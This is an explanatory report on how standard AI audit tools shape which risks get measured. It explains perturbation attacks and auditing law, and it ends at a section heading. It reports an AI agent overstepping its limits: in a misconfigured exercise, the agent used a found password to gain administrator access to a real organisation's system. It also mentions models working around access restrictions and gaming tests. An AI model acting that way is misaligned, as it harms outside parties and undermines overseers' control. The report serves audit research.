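# How Auditors' Standard Tools Shape Which AI Risks Get Measured

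## What is an AI audit, and what tools do auditors use?

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It is a compliance audit if the criteria come from a law, a standard or the developer's own published rules. Auditors often work with toolkits, which are ready-made software, metrics, test sets and checklists. Some of the best-known toolkits were developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories, out of concern that a small change to a photograph would make the program sort it wrongly. Many of the systems that companies now deploy are agents, which take a series of actions with tools (a browser, a command line, a payment account) to complete a task. Agents can fail in ways that have little to do with misread photographs. This report examines whether the older toolkits determine which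 risks auditors measure, and whether they are the cause when an audit misses the newer failures.

AI Verify's *Image Corruption Toolbox*, part of a testing toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022, tests how accurately a classifier labels blurred photographs. The user uploads test images with their correct labels. The software blurs every image in six ways (defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion and zoom), at five levels of severity each, and calculates the classifier's accuracy for each of the thirty combinations. The user can then compare these figures with the accuracy on the clean images. The blurring code is also available as a separate package, *aiverify-blur-corruptions*, which anyone can install with one command. An auditor with a labelled test set and a laptop could probably finish the test in an afternoon.

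In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was working as an agent on a cybersecurity exercise. SecurityWeek reported that the model got into an outside organisation's real system, found a password stored there and used it to gain administrator-level access, and that it mistook the system for part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

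Blurring images would not have revealed this, because the agent wasn't classifying images. It took a series of actions, any of which could be fine with permission and wrong without it. Blur tests aren't expected to catch such problems, but an auditor who has only blur tests and similar tools may run them, file the results and look no further.

### Four things called an audit

The word "audit" covers several activities that differ in who does them and what they produce, but all of them use a baseline for comparison. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) defines AI auditing as a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards or regulations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) classifies audits as ethical, legal or technical according to their baseline, and adds that a single audit can combine all three.

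The simplest kind of AI audit is a technical test of a model. The developer's own engineers, a consultancy or a university group may run it. They test the model against established benchmarks for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and reliability, and produce a set of scores, usually with a report. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* points out that auditors who want to establish legal compliance typically rely on technical methods for their evidence. A model's scores on blurred images, for example, can therefore become part of the evidence that it complies with the law.

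In product law, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows, before it sells a product, that the product meets the legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires one for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 43, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) assesses itself in seven of the eight, with no outside inspector. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider that has fully applied the relevant European technical standards may either assess itself or use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments. The provider must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if neither standards nor official substitutes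 for them exist. AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that sector, with the AI Act's requirements added.

Under the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, self-assessment consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the system complies with the essential requirements. And it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Annex VI specifies no particular test. Test results enter the assessment through the documentation, so the assessment depends heavily on which tests the provider chose to run and write up.

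No company has yet had to go through this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites trouble with the technical standards as one cause of the delay. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the first of these dates are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The Commission may later extend notified-body review to the other seven areas, but the Act requires it to consider first whether notified bodies have the capacity (European Commission, *Article 43*).

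To certify a management system, an accredited certification body visits an organisation, checks how it runs its AI work (who is responsible for what, how it handles risk, what records it keeps) against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and issues a certificate. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers must know and do. IEC (2025), ISO's partner in this work, describes such certification as a "third-party conformity assessment activity", using the phrase in a wider sense than European product law does. The certificate covers the organisation's management and does not score any model, so a company could hold one even if nobody had ever tested its agents for deception.

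The last kind of audit is third-party review of a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that this should mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. In their view, no review fully met that definition at the end of 2025. Instead, there was a patchwork of evaluations by non-profit groups such as METR and by government institutes in Britain and the United States. Developers took part voluntarily, and the terms were usually set in confidential contracts.

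At best, such a review ends in a published opinion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach even the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

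### Five families of tools

Most of what auditors take off the shelf falls into five families.

- Robustness tools alter a model's inputs and check whether its outputs hold up: AI Verify's *Robustness Toolbox*, designed mainly for images, uses a search procedure called a boundary attack to make altered copies of the test data and charts the accuracy on both versions.
- Fairness tools compare a model's results across groups of people: Fairlearn, an open-source package that began at Microsoft, can calculate how far the rate of job offers differs between men and women.
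- Explainability tools estimate which parts of an input drove an output: SHAP splits a single prediction, say a refused loan, into contributions from income, age, past debts and so on.
- Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a scoring rule: MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the score is the share that a language model answers correctly.
- Checklists are questions for the people who build or run a system: the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2020, runs from human oversight to accountability.

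Each family of tools makes assumptions about the system being audited. The *Image Corruption Toolbox* offers nineteen kinds of corruption, including rain, fog and snow, and each needs a file of correct labels to produce a score. Standard fairness metrics need decisions to compare across groups, and SHAP needs a prediction to break down. These tools suit a model that takes one input and returns one output, but there is no obvious point at which to apply them to an agent that spends three hours on a server.

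Benchmarks and checklists have more flexible formats. A benchmark task can be an afternoon's work in a simulated office, and a checklist can include any question its author thinks of, such as whether the system might exceed its permissions. If benchmarks and checklists also omit the failures of agents, their format can't be the reason.

### What auditors can see and what they look for

Auditors need access to a system to use their tools on it. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and read the outputs, much as a customer can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the calculations that run between input and output. Both the blur test and the boundary attack can work with black-box access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models get only black-box access,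 although a small and growing number of projects with government institutes have included more, such as access to internal documents or a model's written reasoning.

The password incident fits neither term well. Anthropic found it in transcripts, the stored records of what the model did during the exercise. Customers never see these records, and they aren't internals in the usual sense. An auditor who had all of the model's weights but no transcripts would very likely have missed the incident.

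Auditors also have to decide whether they are measuring capability, which is what a model can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. For example, finding a password on a server and logging in with it is a capability that a firm selling security testing may well want. An auditor studying propensity would test whether the model does this on a job where nobody authorised it. To measure capability, an evaluator sets the task plainly, gives the model every help and records how well it does. To measure propensity, the evaluator needs a situation in which the model could misbehave but has not been told to, and the result may change with the details of the scenario or if the model recognises that it is probably being tested. Accuracy on blurred photographs is a measure of capability, and propensity hardly comes up for a classifier because it can only classify.

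Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors of frontier models focus on capability and, increasingly, on propensity, such as a model's tendency to deceive. The assessors give comparatively little attention to how companies govern their risks.

Misalignment is mostly a matter of propensity: a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. Brundage and colleagues class it as "unintended system behaviour", alongside ordinary accidents. They explain that "unintended" refers to human intentions, since the system may be acting coherently towards a goal of its own. Other classifications treat misalignment as a separate category. Anthropic's full pilot report (2025) distinguishes sabotage, its main concern, from a wider range of misalignment that includes less dramatic behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing code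 that passes a test without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases of models that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, with minimal harm by the company's account.

The password case counts under the definition above, because nobody intended the model to use that method against a real organisation. One could argue that the people who built the exercise made the mistake, and that the model did roughly what a security exercise calls for. Both descriptions can be true, and an audit criterion would have to specify which one counts as a failure.

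### How a risk comes to be measured

Five things have to happen before a risk turns into a figure or a finding that outsiders can use.

1. Someone names the risk.
2. Someone turns it into a property that a test can check.
3. A tool for that test exists.
4. The auditor has the access and the money to use the tool.
5. Someone reports the result.

Auditors can easily measure how well a model handles blurred photographs. Engineers named the problem long ago, accuracy at a given severity of blur is well defined, the tool is free and needs only black-box access, and the software draws the chart. An audit of misalignment can run into difficulty at every one of these steps, from naming the problem to charting the result.

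Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with recent rules and found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully covers unintended system behaviour, while the companies' own policies and the California and New York laws on frontier AI cover it partially. Getting this risk named in the rules is therefore perhaps the smallest obstacle to auditing it. The two state laws omit other risks, including harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so an audit against those laws alone would have no criterion for these harms.

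Defining the property is harder. "The agent uses no credential that it was not given" sounds testable, and the January incident fails by that definition. The same incident might pass under a similar definition, "The agent does not knowingly break a rule," because the model apparently mistook the outside system for a legitimate target. Brundage and colleagues also list construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, among the weaknesses of existing benchmarks.

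Anthropic had to build its own search tool. The first scan, run by an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that included the password incident. Staff found that batch in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Developers can build tools to find this kind of failure, but an outside auditor could not use them without the transcripts, which the developer holds.

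That is a problem of access, and money is a problem too. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more when they are meant to give more confidence, and they note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even when a test is completed, the public may learn little about it. The system cards that developers publish with their models sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often omit details of the methods used.

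A risk can drop out at any of the five steps, and a missing tool is only one of several explanations. A clear case would be a risk that someone has named and defined, and that an auditor has the access and budget to measure, but for which no instrument exists. Such cases may be rare because the steps affect each other. An auditor who has a blur test may come to define robustness as whatever that test measures, which narrows the definition without anyone noticing that a tool is missing. Conversely, few people will pay to build an instrument for a risk that no law or standard mentions, and in that case the tool is missing because of an earlier decision.

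## How does a perturbation test work, and what does it assume?

A perturbation test changes an input slightly and checks whether the output changes or becomes wrong. Auditors have many tools for this, probably because researchers found a striking failure early, in systems that were easy to experiment on. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a particular wrong answer. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several altered photographs as ostriches, although a person would struggle to tell them from the originals. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

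Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures, which suggests that the weakness was not peculiar to one network. The alterations also did far more damage than random noise. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them barely readable to people, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

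### Which changes count as small

A test needs a rule for which changes to the input it permits. Let x be the original input, written as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), and let δ be the change. The perturbation set contains every x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε, a limit the tester chooses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this set as a formal description of the attacker's power.

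The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single number, written ℓ∞. Another, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the two lists, so it allows a large change to one pixel if the others barely change. A third, ℓ0, is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives 8/255 as the standard ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under this limit, a pixel with a brightness of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change to any value from 112 to 128. If the limit, ε, were instead 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could pass.

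### The fast gradient sign method

The 2013 search was slow because it solved a separate optimisation problem for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a method that needs one forward and one backward pass through the model.

1. Give the model an image and its correct label, and compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
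2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Classify the altered image and see whether the label has changed.

The altered image is x + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient. The tester needs white-box access because the gradient comes from calculations inside the model.

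A classifier with three inputs shows why this works. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes". Let ε be 0.1. The most damaging change lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, giving (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.15, and the answer flips to "no". Any ε above 0.2 / 3.5, or about 0.057, is enough to flip the answer for this input.

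Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decided whether each input went up or down by 0.1, only two of the eight possible combinations would flip the answer. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the worst-case shift in the score is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, while random changes tend to cancel out. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift.

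Their experiments confirmed this for simple models. The attack raised the error rate of a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this three-input sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation when it found that networks are considerably less linear along the path the attack takes than in random directions. An auditor can still use the attack without knowing why it works.

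### Many small steps

If a network responds nonlinearly to pixel changes, one big step may miss a mistake that several small steps would find. The repeated form of the attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves each pixel by a small amount, recomputes the gradient at the new image and moves again. After each step, it projects the image back into the perturbation set. Under the ℓ∞ measure, this means moving any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The tester usually starts from a random point in the set and may repeat the procedure from other points.

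Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that any attack using gradients can do, though they presented this as a conjecture and allowed that rare, much worse points might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack and applies it to newer general-purpose models that accept images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the strongest white-box attack to date, but adds that not many people are looking for strong attacks any more.

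The usual result of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after the permitted perturbations. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, but only 610 after PGD alters them. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 61%. Mądry and colleagues trained models on adversarial examples to raise robust accuracy, and reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

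The 61% is an upper limit. The attack found a harmful change for 340 of the images that the model had got right and none for the other 610, but a better attack might find harmful changes for some of those.

### Attacks that need only the answer

An outside auditor often can't compute gradients. Gradients can also mislead an auditor who has full access, because some defences flatten or scramble them while leaving the model as fragile as before, a problem called gradient masking. The boundary attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids both problems by using only the model's final label. This is the attack in AI Verify's Robustness Toolbox.

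The software starts with a large change to the photograph and gradually reduces it. It first generates images of pure random noise until the model gives one a different label from the original photograph's. It then takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the photograph, and checks the model's label. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the photograph and checks again. It keeps steps that leave the label wrong and discards the rest. When far fewer than half of the sideways steps succeed, it shortens them. After many repetitions, the noise has become an image very close to the photograph that the model still mislabels.

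Although the attack ignores the model's internals, it performs nearly as well as attacks that use them. Brendel and colleagues fooled VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, with changes about half as large, by mean squared difference, as those from one of the best gradient attacks, and about one and a half times as large as those from another. They also fooled two commercial Clarifai systems that recognised brands and celebrities. The main drawback is the number of queries, since every step requires at least one.

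### Blur, noise and other corruptions

A corruption test measures how much a model's performance suffers when photographs are degraded in ways that could happen without an attacker, such as blur, grain or poor contrast. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a Python package for robustness testing, includes Gaussian blur, three kinds of noise and contrast reduction alongside its adversarial attacks. For each image, it searches for the least blur that changes the model's label. AI Verify instead uses fixed severity levels, which give figures that are easier to put in a report.

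Good results on noise, blur or fog tests don't carry over to adversarial tests. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no special training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%. A company that makes road cameras may reasonably care more about fog than about an attacker who calculates pixel values, so a blur or fog test would suit it better than PGD. But a good result on that test wouldn't be evidence that the cameras are secure against attack.

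### What formal verification adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that the answer can't be changed, since a better attack might succeed. Formal verification aims to prove that no change within the perturbation set will alter the answer. For the three-input classifier, the proof is short. The score can fall by at most 3.5 × ε, which is 0.175 when ε is 0.05. It started at 0.2, so it stays above zero for every change in the set.

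Proving that no allowed change to an image will alter a deep network's label requires approximation. One common method replaces each pixel with the full range of values it may take and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the image is safe. The calculated ranges become wider than the true ones along the way, so the method often fails to prove safety for images that are safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most frequent label. The tester can then calculate a minimum ℓ2 distance that an attacker would have to move the image to change that label. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original without the noise does not get it.

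Attacks give an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If a verifier could prove 480 of the 1,000 images safe, robust accuracy would lie between 48% and 61%. But verifiers can have bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that exposed some in three established verifiers. Even a correct proof covers only the changes that the tester allowed. If the limit was 0.05 per pixel, the proof doesn't cover a photograph rotated by ten degrees.

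### From research code to ready-made libraries

For the first few years, researchers mostly wrote their own attack code, which made their results hard to compare. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explained in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a high score might come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. CleverHans supplied reference implementations of the main attacks and asked users to report the software's version number and every setting. The report's example, paraphrased, is an accuracy of 97.9% against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, using CleverHans v2.1.0. Anyone can reproduce that result, but it comes from a single one-step attack, so readers can't infer from it how the model would do against PGD.

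A year later, Foolbox addressed this more directly. To run a test, the user supplies a model, a criterion for what counts as a failure (usually a wrong label), a measure of distance and an attack algorithm. Rauber and colleagues preferred to report the smallest change that causes a failure, averaged over many images, rather than accuracy at a fixed ε. They warned that finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, and that a failed search can easily mislead people into thinking a model is robust. They advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds.

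IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) began in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains that the user wraps a model in a standard interface, and any compatible attack in the library can then run on it. The tester passes in a batch of inputs and gets back altered copies. Because the interface hides the underlying software's details, the same attack code can work on models from many machine-learning frameworks. According to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI projects, IBM handed the toolbox over to it in July 2020. VentureBeat reported that IBM had developed ART as part of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, in which "deception" means people deceiving AI systems.

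IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page defines the four families of attack that ART covers. Evasion changes a model's behaviour by modifying its inputs, and everything described so far is evasion. Poisoning tampers with the training data, for instance so that a small mark in the corner of an image later triggers the wrong label. Extraction steals a model by sending it queries, as a competitor might do to copy a paid service. Inference attacks the privacy of the training data, for example by working out whether it included a particular patient's record. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, found more poisoning attacks and defences in ART than in any other library.

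The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lists tables, audio and video as well as images among its data types, and its evasion attacks include several against speech recognition and one against malware detectors. When IBM Research released version 1.4, it noted that support for tables matters in business, where much of the data is in that form. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* page lists classification, object detection, speech recognition and generation as tasks that the library supports.

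ART's support for language models is limited. Version 1.16.0 added a wrapper for models built with Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.16.0* notes. In January 2024, a contributor, f4str, proposed a wrapper specifically for language models in *Hugging Face Language Models Implementation*. It could run a model and return its output, but it didn't provide loss gradients, and attacks were to be added later. The proposal was still open that May. It doesn't appear in NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0* notes, and the documentation's list of modules has no entry for language models. An auditor who wants to attack a chatbot would do better with a separate library, such as Intel's LLMart, or with SecML-Torch's *secmlt.models.hugging_face package*, which wraps models that generate text.

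The library's latest release is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed it as the newest version and showed about 27,700 downloads in the preceding 30 days, including automated ones. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes list the main additions in 1.20.0 as support for newer versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, and a robustness score that uses generative models. So people still use the library a good deal, and its most recent additions have been mainly in computer vision.

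### Four assumptions

A threat model is the set of assumptions behind a test about who or what causes harm, what they know and what they can do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an attack by its goal, its permitted strategies and the attacker's level of knowledge. In PGD, the goal is a wrong label, the attacker may make any change within ε, and the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Most perturbation tests also make four broader assumptions that their users seldom have to write down.

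The tester knows the right answer because each photograph comes with a label, and the altered copy keeps that label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. If the user supplies no label, ART compares the model's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original. This comparison checks consistency rather than correctness, since a model could give the same wrong answer both times.

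A perturbation test assumes that each input produces one output. ART's classifier interface takes a batch of inputs and returns a table with one row for each, and the rows don't affect each other. Speech recognition and object detection produce richer outputs, a transcript or a set of boxes, but still only one for each recording or picture.

A perturbation test assumes that a small change to an input doesn't change its meaning. Szegedy and colleagues state this outright, writing that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". This is nearly always true for photographs when ε, the limit on the size of the change, is modest. The assumption is less reliable for other kinds of input. If a lender requires an income of £20,000, raising an applicant's income from £19,900 to £20,100 should change the decision, and it would be a mistake to count that as a failure. Adding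 the word "not" to a written contract is also a small edit, but it can reverse the meaning of a clause.

A perturbation test assumes that harm comes from outside the model. In all four of ART's families, someone attacks the model. Corruption tests have no attacker, but the source of the disturbance, such as fog or a shaky hand, is still outside the model. Neither kind of test covers harm that starts with the system's own course of action.

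### Criticism from within the field

The sharpest early objections came from people who had helped build the field. Ian Goodfellow, first author of the fast gradient sign paper, co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Those papers assumed that an attacker must start from a given image and change it imperceptibly, but real attackers seldom work under such a rule.

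Gilmer and colleagues' best example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they won't mind as long as they can watch the fight, so the pirate has to preserve the content but doesn't have to hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of constraints on attackers. The strictest allows only changes that no human could detect. Looser ones allow any change that keeps the content, or any input that looks unsuspicious, and at the far end there is no constraint at all. Much of the work they criticised sat near the strict end, but they struggled to find a convincing real case for the strictest constraint. Even an attack on a voice assistant through an innocent-sounding recording needs some convenient assumptions,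 such as a device that never confirms a command aloud.

They exempted research with other motives, such as understanding how networks learn, and older security work on spam and malware, where researchers had started from real opponents. The small-perturbation test also has a fair defense. A model that fails when the attacker may change each pixel by only 8 steps out of 255 will also fail against an attacker who may do that and more, so a bad result is informative under almost any threat model. A good result is much less informative, because the perturbation set never included the pirate's cropped video. Compliance files are likely to contain more good results than bad ones, so the criticism is more serious for audits than for research.

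The underlying weakness is still there. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it in convolutional networks, the classic design for image classifiers. Talluri's 2026 review of nine sources finds that the measurement problems persist too. One of the nine, a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks that ART now includes. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A drop of that size would lower the score in the example above from 61% to 51% or less, even though the model was the same.

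Talluri also objects to testing against a single measure of perturbation size, because real attackers combine geometric changes, content changes and compression. A 2023 study by Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the testers could pick the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. Leading models tested with Talluri's open-source framework showed a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. An auditor who accurately reports the average could therefore still lead readers to greatly overestimate how robust a model is.

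These complaints overlap with those of 2018, but the remedy is mostly more testing of the same kind, with more attacks, more measures of perturbation size and a report of the worst case. That would better measure how easily someone can fool a model. Talluri also lists types of evidence missing from the nine sources, including field studies of attacks on deployed systems, observations of security staff at work, and studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

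## Do official guides and test kits tell auditors to use perturbation tests?

They do, mostly as recommendations. The EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples, and Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests ART and Foolbox as tools for complying with the Act. The Singapore government's toolkit runs a boundary attack on loan data. None of these documents requires a particular test. Some mention agents, but almost all the worked examples and software are for systems that take one input and return one answer.

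### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act sets rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must reach a suitable standard in all three and keep to it for its whole lifecycle. Paragraph 4 is about accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 is about attackers. A system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance, and the provider must, where appropriate, take measures against five things:

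- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information about the training data or the model
- model flaws, which the Act does not define

Most of this list matches the attacks in ART. Evasion and poisoning are two of the library's four families of attack, and confidentiality attacks cover the other two, extraction and inference. The Linux Foundation lists 39 attack modules across the four, so a provider could get much of its evidence on paragraph 5 from one free library. The legislators and the library's developers could have drawn on the same research, so the overlap doesn't show that the legislators copied the software. The article calls for measures against attacks but doesn't mention tests, so a provider could try to comply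 by strictly limiting who can query the model. It would probably still want a test to show that its measures work.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's legal terms to the ones engineers use. Non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noisy data or images from a new X-ray machine, corresponds to "robustness" in paragraph 4, while adversarial robustness corresponds to "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5. A blur score and a PGD score are therefore evidence for two different legal requirements, and a provider can't use one in place of the other. The paper also places jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety constraints, under cybersecurity, so paragraph 5 applies to more than image classifiers.

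Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart in machine learning for the legal term "model flaws." In ordinary software, a flaw usually means a coding error, but the attacks listed beside the term exploit models that are working properly. Because the term appears among the cybersecurity rules, Nolte and colleagues would read it as a flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. On that reading, misalignment with no attacker involved, such as an agent overstepping its permissions, is not a model flaw in the legal sense.

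Paragraph 4 would fit such a case better. The model in the January password incident mistook a real server for part of an exercise, which is arguably an error in its interaction with another system. So the law's wording could cover at least some agent failures. But the standard tests for this kind of robustness use blur, noise and similar corruptions.

Another mismatch is that the Act regulates whole systems, including sensors, databases, user interfaces and network connections, while most research on robustness tests models. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring assessors to evaluate each component separately and then use those results to derive one for the system. They mention interdependencies between technical solutions as a challenge for this approach, and the challenge could be large with agents. A model's skill at finding passwords does no harm in a sealed simulation,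 and most programs can have an internet connection without causing harm, but the combination of the two caused the trouble in January.

### The Spanish cybersecurity guide

The guides to the Act published by Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), came out of a regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies worked through the rules with officials and technical advisers. AESIA offers them as practical recommendations that are not legally binding, for use until the EU approves its own technical standards. It revised them on 10 December 2025 and planned another revision after the Digital Omnibus. The guides are for providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), not outside auditors, but most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so many readers will be auditing their own work.

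Much of the cybersecurity guide consists of tables that pair each vulnerability with suitable controls. For the failure to detect abnormal inputs, the guide lists ART and Foolbox as examples of open-source tools that specialise in detecting them. ART does include detectors among its defences, but Foolbox generates adversarial examples and doesn't detect them. A provider who installed Foolbox because of this entry would get an attack library instead of a detector. The entry looks like a list of well-known names, and an auditor in a hurry could easily treat it as one.

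ART comes up again as a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The concern here is backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. AESIA specifies that the tests should include evasion, extraction and inversion attacks. Inversion attacks try to recover information about the training data. AESIA also recommends that periodic audits include simulated adversarial attacks to uncover undocumented defects. This is the closest either guide comes to a direct instruction to auditors.

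The cybersecurity guide uses two imaginary systems as examples. One decides applications for public aid, and the other records attendance at work by recognising employees on camera. In the attendance example, the risk analysis considers an employee who wears a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern so that the camera takes him for someone else or fails to find him in the database. The provider responds with regular penetration tests, quarterly internal reviews and an annual external audit. In the aid example, a "red team" writes automated attacks that rerun whenever the developers change the model. These precautions are sensible, but both systems only produce a decision or a record, so the examples give no reason to test what a system might do with a password.

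Some passages point to a wider range of risks. AESIA warns readers that its lists are not exhaustive. In the chapter on training data, it recommends three lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, for up-to-date information, and one covers language models and generative AI. It also suggests real-time monitoring for unusual patterns in a system's behaviour, which might catch an agent that starts logging in to unfamiliar machines. Another passage describes a system that creates so many files that it disrupts the computer it runs on. AESIA classes this as a denial-of-service attack, in which an outsider deliberately exhausts the system's resources, although the description also fits a runaway agent.

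The guide's advice on access shows the same assumption more clearly. AESIA recommends that a provider make one inventory of assets, such as data, models and software, and another of actors, and then give each actor the fewest privileges possible. The actors are data scientists, developers, administrators and other staff, while the AI system is an asset to protect from people. An agent with its own login would belong in both inventories, but a provider who followed the guide closely might restrict access to the agent without recording which assets the agent itself can use.

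### Changing five words in a hundred

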